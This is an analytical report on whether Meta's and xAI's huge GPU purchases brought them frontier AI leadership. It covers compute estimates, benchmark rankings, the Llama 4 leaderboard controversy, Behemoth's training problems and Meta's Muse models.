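# Meta's and xAI's GPU buildouts and whether they bought frontier leadership

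## How computing power and frontier leadership are measured

Training and running a large AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, so the companies that build these models have competed for the chips to do it since the early 2020s. Meta and xAI bought chips on a scale few rivals could match. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, said in January 2024 that it would have 350,000 of Nvidia's top AI chips by the end of the year. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it took the name SpaceXAI after SpaceX bought it in 2026. It built a group of data centers called Colossus around Memphis, Tennessee. Both companies wanted to make the best AI models in the world, and this report is about whether the chips got them there.

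The answer depends on how one counts chips and how one ranks models, and there is more than one defensible way to do each.

### What the chips do

Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia first sold them for drawing video-game images, which, like training a neural network, requires a great many small calculations that can run in parallel. The H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023 and 2024, has become the usual unit for counting computing power, or "compute". "Compute" can also mean the total number of calculations used for a task.

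Few large fleets consist of H100s alone. Google and Amazon design their own chips, the TPU and Trainium, and Nvidia has released faster generations since the H100. Analysts therefore convert mixed fleets into H100-equivalents. The research group Epoch AI, in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100.

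H100-equivalents measure theoretical arithmetic capacity. They leave out memory, networking and whether chips sit idle. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that global capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. Two fleets with the same count in H100-equivalents may therefore differ considerably in what they can do for users.

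Chips are used mainly for training and inference. Training produces a model, which learns to predict text from large datasets during pre-training and later receives rewards for completing tasks during reinforcement learning. Inference is running the finished model for users. A chip that is answering customers' questions is unavailable for building the next model. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

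Developers with very many chips are informally called "GPU rich", and those with few are called "GPU poor". The labels spread in 2023, when the research firm SemiAnalysis used them to separate a handful of companies with tens of thousands of Nvidia's best chips from everyone else. They blur a distinction that matters a great deal for Meta and xAI.

### Chips owned, chips used and chips in one training run

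A company can own more than twice the computing power available to its AI lab, and Meta is the clearest example. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Meta's holdings at about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. About 1.7 million were in operation, and the rest were in transit or awaiting installation. Many of the working chips ran the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram, so Epoch assigned roughly half of the operating capacity to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the AI organization Meta formed in mid-2025. A small amount of rented capacity brought the lab's total to about 1 million H100-equivalents.

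A single training run takes a far smaller number. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s in 2024, and that was one of the biggest known runs of its time, with about twice the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. For Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest run Meta disclosed in 2025, it used 32,000. By Epoch's estimate Meta had owned more than 700,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, so the run occupied less than 5 percent of the fleet. (Even the number of chips in a run does not settle how much compute went into the model, since a run can last for weeks or for months.)

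Google owns more AI compute than any other company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates its fleet at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. But about half of that compute serves Google's cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers. Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, shares the rest with search, advertising and other products.

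OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI notes that, before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major stand-alone AI developer that owned most of its compute.

### Who had how much

Epoch published a first set of estimates in May 2026, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. By these estimates, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Anthropic had substantially fewer, though probably over 1 million. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's AI compute, but the share that went to their labs was uncertain. Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented, but Epoch thought Meta's lab probably had less to use than OpenAI did.

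In September Epoch put numbers on all five labs. The table gives its median estimates in H100-equivalents.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range, end of 2025 | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent's |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented |
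| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly its parent's |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

By median estimates, neither Meta's lab nor xAI had the most compute at the end of 2024 or the end of 2025. xAI and Anthropic had about the same amount at the end of 2024. A year later, Anthropic had nearly twice as much as xAI, using chips it did not own.

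The estimates differ in reliability. OpenAI's is fairly reliable because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centers (1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025), and Epoch got a similar figure, 1.64 million, by working from OpenAI's reported spending instead. SpaceXAI's rests largely on company statements about Colossus, although the documentation gives a slightly higher median, 635,000. Anthropic's is less reliable because it starts from a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a rival with an incentive to impress its own investors, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud compute that year. Meta's depends on how the company divides its chips between its lab and its recommendation systems, which it does not disclose. Epoch assumed a share between 33 and 80 percent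 and called the method "vibe-sy". The ranges for Anthropic and Meta overlap so much that their order is unknown.

The figures are also nearly a year old, and the fleets have grown quickly since. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. Comparing the table with a late-2026 ranking of models would therefore match current models with chip fleets from nearly a year earlier.

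### Ranking the models

The "frontier" is the level of the most capable models available at a given date. Commentators usually measure it by either a combined score on difficult tests or a poll of users.

The best-known composite is the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, version 5, current since October 27, 2026, is a weighted average of nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. One coding test, FrontierCode 2.0, has 132 tasks in real open-source projects, graded on whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. In one science test, models carry out 70 research workflows on a computer. A test of factual knowledge gives credit for right answers and separately for declining to guess. Tests with private questions or withheld answers make up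 60 percent of the weight, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the tests.

At the launch of version 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. Google came next, with Gemini 4 Argon at 50. Among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI scored highest with 46, though Moonshot had not yet released the weights. The best models with released weights, also Chinese, scored 32.

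Three weeks later, by November 17, the order had changed. Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, according to its Artificial Analysis page, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. Google had gained ten points with one release. Opus 5.5's score had moved from 58 in October to 59, so a one-point lead means little.

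A larger problem for following a company over time is that the Index's scores jump when the tests change, so they are comparable only within the same version. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reported that version 4.0 cut the top score from 73 to 50 in January 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had 66 points on September 1, according to a post that 24/7 Wall St. reprinted as *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026). Eight days later, after the release of version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed it at 53, though the model had not become worse. A new version can also change the gaps between competitors. Open-weight models trailed the leader by 3 points in version 4.3 and by 12 in version 5, largely because they did badly on the new tests.

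The choice of tests also matters within a single version. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 led three of the nine tests and five other models led the other six, including one of Meta's Muse models, which led on questions about long PDF documents. The suite is mainly English text, so work on images, speech or other languages does little to raise a developer's score.

The Index's headline scores come from models run at their most expensive settings. Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs ten times as much per task. Fable 5.2 at maximum effort takes about 44 minutes and costs $26.54 per task. The Index therefore partly measures how much inference compute a developer lets its model use on a problem, which makes it harder to use the scores to judge what developers gain from having more compute.

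Polls of users avoid some of these difficulties. On the website Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, as in chess. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), reported the ranking for November 16 to 22. Google held the first three places, with Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1527. A Muse model from Meta was fourth. Claude Fable 5.2, the leader of the Intelligence Index, was seventh at 1503, tied with Claude Opus 4.6, a much older Anthropic model.

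Those gaps are small. Under the standard Elo formula, a 24-point lead means that voters prefer the higher-rated model about 53 times in 100. IT之家 cautions that the votes reflect users' subjective preference and that differences within the margin of error count as ties. Voters can easily judge whether an answer is clear and pleasant to read. It is harder for them to check a long physics derivation or a day's worth of programming, and the leading models now differ most on that sort of work. The Index is the better guide to who has the most capable model, with the poll as a check on it. A company that does well on only one of the two has a weaker claim to lead than one that does well on both.

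### Three claims about chips and leadership

Owning the most chips does not seem to be enough to lead, contrary to the boldest claim people have drawn from the buildouts. Google owns the most, and in November it led the Arena poll but stood third on the Index, behind two companies that own almost none. A fairer version of the claim would count the chips a lab can use rather than the chips it owns. Meta and xAI are a weaker test of that version than their announcements suggest, since neither appears to have had the largest supply.

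A more modest claim is that a developer needs access to very large amounts of compute to lead, whether or not it owns the chips. The November Index fits this claim well, since its top three developers also have the three highest medians in Epoch's table. But leading may also help a company get more compute, because a leading model earns money that can be used to rent more chips. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A developer that reached the top with a small fleet would be evidence against the claim. Moonshot AI came closest in July, when its Kimi K3 ranked third on an earlier version of the Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Epoch's table covers only American labs, so it has no figure for Moonshot's compute.

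Another claim is that a large fleet lets a company that has fallen behind catch up quickly. Testing it requires dates as well as scores, to show when the company was behind, how long it took to close the gap, and whether it stayed level once rivals released their next models. The fleet's effect is harder to isolate here than in the other two claims, because a company rich enough to buy hundreds of thousands of GPUs can also hire its competitors' researchers.

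## Meta's 350,000 H100s and the reception of Llama 4

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the plan for 350,000 H100s on Instagram and Threads on January 18, 2024. Counting its other GPUs, he said, the company would end the year with "almost 600,000 H100s equivalents of compute" (Tom's Hardware, *Meta will have 350,000 of Nvidia's fastest AI GPUs*). For comparison, Reuters (2024) reported that Oracle had brought a system of 32,000 H100s online and that Amazon was building one with 100,000 of its own Trainium2 chips. Two months later, Meta (2024) repeated the pledge in an engineering post and explained why: "To lead in developing AI means leading investments in hardware infrastructure."

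### Whether Meta kept the pledge

Meta very probably acquired the 350,000 H100s that Zuckerberg promised by the end of 2024. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought about 224,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the family that includes the H100) in 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and 150,000 Nvidia GPUs in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware. The total of 374,000 slightly exceeds the target, although some of the chips may have been other Hopper models and some may not have been running by December.

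The larger figure of 600,000 depended on chips from other suppliers. A forum post, *Some stats on AMD vs NVDA AI processors*, relays Omdia's estimate that Meta also received 173,000 GPUs from Nvidia's rival AMD in 2024. Counting each as one H100 brings the total to 547,000, excluding older hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had more than 700,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. In *AI Infra at Meta*, Meta researcher Wes Bland (2025) put the Nvidia chips alone at over 600,000 H100-equivalents, but he was speaking in August 2025, when Meta was already installing Nvidia's next generation of chips.

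Omdia estimated that Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI with computing power, bought 485,000 Hopper chips in 2024, more than twice as many as Meta.

Meta bought its GPUs for recommendation models as well as language models. Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that the H100 purchases grew out of Reels, Meta's short-video product, which needed more GPUs to train its models. Meta (2025) later explained that short videos take more computation to recommend because the feed has to pick from everything anyone has uploaded, separately for each viewer. Facebook used to rank posts from a user's friends, typically a few hundred people. Meta's first AI clusters, of about 4,000 GPUs, trained these ranking and recommendation models.

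Meta told investors on its first-quarter 2025 earnings call that most of its capital spending supported the "core" business (quoted in Dylan Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025, *Meta Superintelligence*, SemiAnalysis). Capital spending covers much more than GPUs, so this gives only a rough idea of how Meta divided its GPU fleet. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI developers had 248,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, which would be about a third of the fleet.

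### What the fleet could have trained

The compute that goes into a training run is the number of chips, times each chip's peak speed, times utilization, times the length of the run. Utilization is the share of the peak that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40 percent utilization, 350,000 of them running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) would deliver:

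350,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.1 × 10^27 operations

Meta trained its largest model of 2024 on a small fraction of the 350,000 H100s. Meta's Llama team reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it trained Llama 3 405B with 3.8 × 10^25 operations on up to 16,384 H100s, at 38 to 43 percent utilization. At the same speed per chip, all 350,000 could have done the work in about three days. The model was still a success. Meta rated it on a par with GPT-4 and let anyone download it, though it trailed the best models of that summer on some tests. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it scored 51 percent, against 59 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

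Llama 4 followed on April 5, 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) introduced three models, all with a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only some of the model's parameters. Scout, the smallest, has 109 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token. Maverick has 400 billion and also uses 17 billion. Behemoth, which Meta previewed but did not release, had nearly 2 trillion and used 288 billion. Meta used Behemoth as a teacher, training Maverick partly to imitate its outputs, a technique known as distillation.

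Meta's announcement gave no compute totals, but a standard rule of thumb estimates them at six operations per active parameter per training token. For Llama 3, the rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches Meta's figure. For Behemoth, with 30 trillion tokens, it gives about 5.2 × 10^25. Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025) lists about 40 trillion tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. The last column of the table shows how long the 350,000 H100s would have needed for each training run at Llama 3's speed per chip.

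| Training run | GPUs | Operations | Time on 350,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not given | 2.2 × 10^24 | 4 hours |
| Llama 4 Scout | Not given | 4.1 × 10^24 | 8 hours |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3 days |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 32,000 | 5.2 × 10^25 | 4 days |
| Hypothetical 90-day run | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 26 days |
| Hypothetical 90-day run | 350,000 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 90 days |

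These estimates are rough and exclude experiments, reinforcement learning and the compute used to run Behemoth as a teacher. But the two models released to the public each used much less training compute than Llama 3 405B, with Maverick using about a seventeenth as much. Behemoth used about 1.4 times as much as Llama 3 405B. Training compute had grown almost fiftyfold from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

No company could simply have used all 350,000 chips to train one model. The GPUs in a training run work in lockstep, so one faulty chip can halt the whole job, and faulty GPUs alone interrupted Llama 3's pre-training 148 times. Distance also slows communication between GPUs. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that messages between GPUs in different buildings of a Meta cluster take 30 times as long as messages within a rack.

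Meta had prepared for a much larger run than Behemoth's. It says that within months it emptied five production data centers to build a single cluster of 129,000 H100s. Si and colleagues wrote communication software for Llama 4 that could handle more than 100,000 GPUs, and they measured start-up times on 96,000. In October 2024 Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was training the Llama 4 models on a cluster "bigger than 100k H100s", according to a transcript from Meta (2024). Meta later gave a figure of 32,000 GPUs for Behemoth. Both statements can be true, because a cluster can run several jobs at once and Zuckerberg was talking about the whole family of models. Still, Behemoth's pre-training used only about a quarter of the 129,000-GPU cluster.

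Meta also did not use those chips especially well. It trained Behemoth in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 can do about twice as fast as 16-bit. But it reported 390 trillion operations a second per GPU, slightly fewer than the 400 trillion it had reached with Llama 3 in 16-bit.

### The launch and the leaderboard

Meta said Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of tests, and roughly matched DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model from China, at reasoning and coding. It also advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, the voting site now called Arena. That rating put Maverick second, or fifth once the site adjusted for answer style, according to the forum thread *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models*.

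Meta's announcement attributed the rating to "an experimental chat version", and users soon noticed that this was not the Maverick they could download. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's head-to-head contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) described the model's answers in them as long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to tighten its rules, in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). When the site added the released version of Maverick, it ranked 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

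Meta had a partial defense. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, acknowledged that LMArena did not expressly forbid customized models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. But readers of the announcement would have taken the score as a sign of how good Maverick was, and it was badly misleading about the version Meta released.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on the site shortly before the launch, or 43 including those on the site's image leaderboard. Google, the next most active company, had tested 10. The researchers, several of whom worked at Meta's competitor Cohere, objected that a company could test many variants and publish only the best score. A variant's score depends partly on which users happen to vote, so the highest of 27 scores will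 tend to overstate that model's quality.

How much this matters is disputed. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 50 points for 20 variants in one part of their paper and about 100 points for 10 variants in another. LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the result depended on how widely the researchers had assumed the variants' scores to vary. They calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrank to nothing as new votes came in. They also said that any developer could test privately, under a policy they had published in March 2024.

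LMArena's argument about luck is more convincing, at least for Maverick, because lucky votes are unlikely to explain a fall from second place to 32nd. Private testing could have helped Meta in another way, by showing it what kind of answer voters liked. A high rating for a model tuned to those preferences would have been an honest measure of voters' taste, but the problem was that Meta released a different model.

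Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later confirmed part of the story. "Results were fudged a little bit," he told the Financial Times in an interview that The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarized in January 2026. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, and that Zuckerberg then "lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organization. LeCun was not a close witness, since by his own account he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. He also considers such models a dead end.

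### What went wrong with Behemoth

In April 2025 Meta wrote that Behemoth was still training but already beat GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on several science and mathematics tests. Meta never released the model, and Glenn Lockwood writes in *Llama 4* that the company abandoned it because it performed poorly. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis published the most detailed explanation in July.

Patel and colleagues start with attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. The computation ordinary attention requires grows with the square of the text's length. To save memory on long texts, Meta divided them into fixed blocks and, in most layers, limited each token's attention to its own block, so the first token of a block had no access to earlier text in those layers. A few layers still covered the whole text, but they think this was too little for step-by-step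 reasoning, because a long chain of reasoning spans several blocks. A sliding window, which moves forward one token at a time, would have avoided the breaks between blocks.

Behemoth's routing also caused trouble. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router matches tokens with "experts", which are separate groups of parameters. Most developers have the router pick the best experts for each token, which can overload the popular experts and leave others with little training. Meta began with the reverse method, in which the router picks the best tokens for each expert. This gives every expert the same amount of work and keeps the GPUs evenly busy, but some tokens are processed by several experts and others by few. The method also works poorly when the model is answering users. During training an expert might choose from 128,000 tokens at once, but a model writing an answer produces one token at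 a time, so there is almost nothing to choose from. Meta switched to the usual method partway through the run, and Patel and colleagues believe the result was clearly worse than if it had used that method from the start.

Meta also switched data sources in the middle of the run, from public collections of web pages to pages from its own web crawler. The change should have been an improvement, but the team had never tried its cleaning process at that scale and struggled to remove junk and duplicates.

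The remaining faults were in how Meta ran the project. According to Patel and colleagues, Meta lacked good tests of how the model handled long texts, so nobody noticed in time that the block design would hurt reasoning. Researchers pursued competing ideas, and no leader chose between them. Meta also made some design changes without running ablations, which are trial runs that compare a model with and without a given change.

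SemiAnalysis presents all this as its belief and publishes no measurements that separate the effects of the different faults. Its account also seems to conflict with LeCun's. He complained that Meta's product teams ignored new ideas and stuck to what was safe and proven, while SemiAnalysis describes a team that put too many unproven ideas into its biggest model. Both could be true of different teams, or of the same team at different times. In both accounts, Meta chose badly among its research ideas.

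### Chips without talent?

People most often conclude from Llama 4 that Meta had the chips but lacked the talent. This explanation has some merit. More GPUs would not have cleaned the data or settled the arguments between researchers, and Meta lost its lead in open-weight models to DeepSeek, a company that US export controls barred from buying H100s.

But "talent" is an imprecise word for what Meta lacked. Meta had released Llama 3 405B less than nine months before Llama 4, so it had recently employed people who could train a very good model. In most of the faults on SemiAnalysis's list, Meta failed to test an idea before adopting it or to decide who was in charge. Either better researchers or better management of the same researchers might have prevented them.

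Meta's model builders also probably didn't have all the chips they wanted. Patel and colleagues, whose article could be cited for the talent theory, name both talent and compute as shortcomings and describe Meta as "GPU-poor" for the number of researchers it had. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI developers had less compute at the end of 2024 than those at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

Most importantly, Llama 4 did not test what Meta's fleet could do. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* puts the frontier training system of 2024 at 100,000 H100s, costing $5 billion to $7 billion. Meta had such a system but pre-trained its flagship model on about a third as many chips. It put 5 × 10^25 operations into a flawed design. If it had put 3 × 10^26 into a sound one and still fallen behind, that would have been strong evidence that compute adds little. The actual result is informative about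 Meta's organization but is very weak evidence about the value of compute.

A defender of the talent theory can answer that Meta's organizational problems caused the small run. Meta had the cluster and the software, and a better-run organization might have used them for something bigger. That is plausible, though Meta has not explained why it settled on 32,000 GPUs, and holding back may have been wise. Eight-bit training was already going slowly, and a run six times as large with the same attention design and dirty data would mostly have been a more expensive failure. On this view, chips and good management are worth much more together than either is alone, and a company with 350,000 H100s has more to lose from bad management than one with 10,000. Zuckerberg decided he was short of both, and in mid-2025 he began a hiring drive while continuing to build data centers.

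## Meta Superintelligence Labs: the hiring drive and the Muse models

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run the new Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2026) treats the investment as a way of hiring Wang and the best people from Scale's evaluation lab. The lab had helped create Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of expert-level questions. Meta had lacked good tests of its own while building Llama 4. Meta could have bought two 100,000-H100 systems, the frontier of training hardware in 2024, for the same money.

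### What Meta paid for people

The Scale deal is the best established of these payments. Both companies announced it, and the price fits the valuation of about $30 billion that SemiAnalysis reported. The other figures come from press and industry accounts. Kan and colleagues write that Meta spent more than $1 billion to buy out the venture fund of Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and Gross, who ran the startup Safe Superintelligence (SSI), both joined Meta.

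Patel and colleagues reported in July 2025 that Meta was generally offering researchers $200 million to $300 million over four years. Even the lower figure was about 100 times what their peers earned. Meta offered some senior people at OpenAI as much as $1 billion, and they declined. Meta does not publish researchers' contracts, so what it actually paid is uncertain.

By the end of June 2025, Meta had reportedly hired at least 14 researchers, most of them from OpenAI. If all 14 accepted typical terms, their pay would total $2.8 billion to $4.2 billion over four years, less than a third of the price of the Scale stake.

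Zuckerberg reportedly tried to buy SSI and another startup, Thinking Machines, but both refused. He then hired many of the people he had wanted. Gross joined from SSI, followed later by Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, and three members of its founding team. Meta also hired Jason Wei, Hyung Won Chung and Zhiqing Sun from OpenAI.

Meta also lost people, including Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist. In April 2026 Meta hired three members of OpenAI's computing team, and by July one of them had quit over the culture of Meta's infrastructure organization. In late May Meta laid off more employees and reorganized, moving about 3,000 engineers into making training data.

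### New data centers and new data

Meta's AI developers also got more compute during the hiring drive. Epoch AI's estimates imply that their compute quadrupled during 2025, from about 250,000 H100-equivalents to about a million.

The first of Meta's new giant sites is Prometheus, in Ohio. Patel and colleagues report that, to build it faster, Meta housed some of the chips in tents, with prefabricated power and cooling equipment and no backup diesel generators. When the local grid could not supply enough power, Meta arranged for two 200-megawatt gas plants on site. By July 2026 Prometheus was partly running, and its planned size had grown from about 1 gigawatt to more than 3, well above OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025.

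Prometheus consists of 27 data centers on six campuses, five of them within 6 kilometers of each other and the sixth 75 to 80 kilometers away. That distance limits how Meta can use all six together. According to Kan and colleagues, a message within one networked group of chips takes 1 to 10 microseconds, but light alone takes 500 microseconds to travel 100 kilometers through fiber. The GPUs in a pre-training run work in lockstep, so the run has to stay within one region. Reinforcement learning tolerates delay much better because copies of a model can attempt tasks in different places and send back the results.

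Meta is building four more sites of at least a gigawatt each, in Louisiana, Texas, Iowa and Indiana. Kan and colleagues projected that by the end of 2026 Meta would have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic, although recommendations and advertising would use a meaningful share of it.

The 3,000 reassigned engineers now write reinforcement learning tasks full-time. Each task needs a problem, a software environment to solve it in, tools, and a verifier that checks the answer. The model should fail at the task sometimes, but not always. Mechanize, a startup that sells such tasks, expects each of its engineers, who earn $400,000 or more a year, to produce one good task a week. At that rate, Meta's group would produce about 150,000 tasks a year. AI labs pay at least $5,000 for a decent coding task, so a year's output would be worth roughly $750 million.

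Meta also began recording its employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements, so that tasks could reflect people's actual work. After a backlash from staff, it strengthened the privacy protections and let employees pause the recording for 30 minutes.

These changes left some of Meta's AI work outside Wang's control. Fortune (2026) reported in April that a separate unit, under an executive named Saba, was working alongside his lab on what an internal memo called a "data engine" for improving Meta's models. Many observers thought Zuckerberg was hedging by keeping product work going while Wang pursued longer-term research.

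### From Muse Spark to version 1.3

MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026, after press reports that Meta had delayed a model code-named Avocado. Unlike the Llama models, Muse Spark was not available for download. Meta acknowledged in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that the model had gaps in coding and long agentic tasks.

Muse Spark was good but not outstanding. It entered the Intelligence Index in fourth place, according to *Life After Llama*. It scored 39.9 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, behind only one model each from Google and OpenAI (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Kan and colleagues judged it more harshly, writing that it trailed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two Chinese open-weight models from around the same time, on most benchmarks. That is compatible with fourth place at launch, because they used different tests and did not limit the comparison to models already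 out on April 8. They also noted that Llama 3 had been the best open model when it was released, so Meta's relative position had worsened.

Meta claimed in its post that its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the training compute. To measure this, Meta trained a series of small models with the new methods and fitted a scaling law, a curve relating training compute to performance. It then compared how much compute the old and new methods needed to reach a given level of performance. A gain of this kind has to come from better methods or better data rather than more chips, and Meta credits both methods and data.

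The result comes from Meta's own tests and covers only pre-training. Maverick was also an easy model to beat. Meta could probably have achieved some of the improvement by using a year's worth of other labs' published research, so the new hires don't deserve all the credit. Muse Spark may still have been expensive to train, because Meta could have put the savings into a larger model.

Meta released three updates over the next five months. Kan and colleagues tried version 1.1 in July and judged it roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, for general agent work. It often ignored warnings instead of fixing them, and they did not plan to move any of their work to it. On a test of factual knowledge, version 1.1 improved mainly by declining to answer more often. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its hallucination rate fell by 35 points while its accuracy stayed about the same.

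Version 1.2 made a large gain on realistic office tasks in August. In September, version 1.3 scored 62 on the Index, behind only two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Meta had given that variant only to selected partners. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that a single test of banking tasks contributed most to the higher score, with version 1.3 scoring 52 percent on it, up from 35 percent for version 1.2.

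### Whether Muse Wonder reached the frontier

Meta followed with Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full on October 12, 2026. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the company trained both at Prometheus and built them on larger base models than Muse Spark's. Wang called them "true frontier models, competitive with the best models in the world" (Fried, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

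The Index initially supported his claim. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reported that Wonder Full scored 56, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Chen's figures for the competitors match those in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

Two weeks later Artificial Analysis introduced version 5, and Meta dropped well behind the leaders. Only the models' rankings can be compared across the two versions.

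| Model | Older Index, September–October 2026 | Version 5, October–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 50 or lower |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | 55 |
| Muse Wonder | – | 44 |

The figure for Wonder Full is an inference. The best model from outside Anthropic and OpenAI scored 50 in Artificial Analysis' first version 5 ranking, so Wonder Full scored at most 50. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives Muse Wonder 44. Wonder Full is the stronger of the two, so it probably scored between 44 and 50.

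None of these models had changed much in two weeks, so the explanation must lie mostly in the tests. Artificial Analysis had added tests of scientific research and of coding in real software projects, and had dropped GDPval-AA, a test of office work. Wonder Full had scored 1857 on GDPval-AA, within the margin of error of first-place Opus 5.5 at 1866. Kan and colleagues had criticized the OpenAI task set behind GDPval-AA because its instructions were far more detailed than anything a real user would write.

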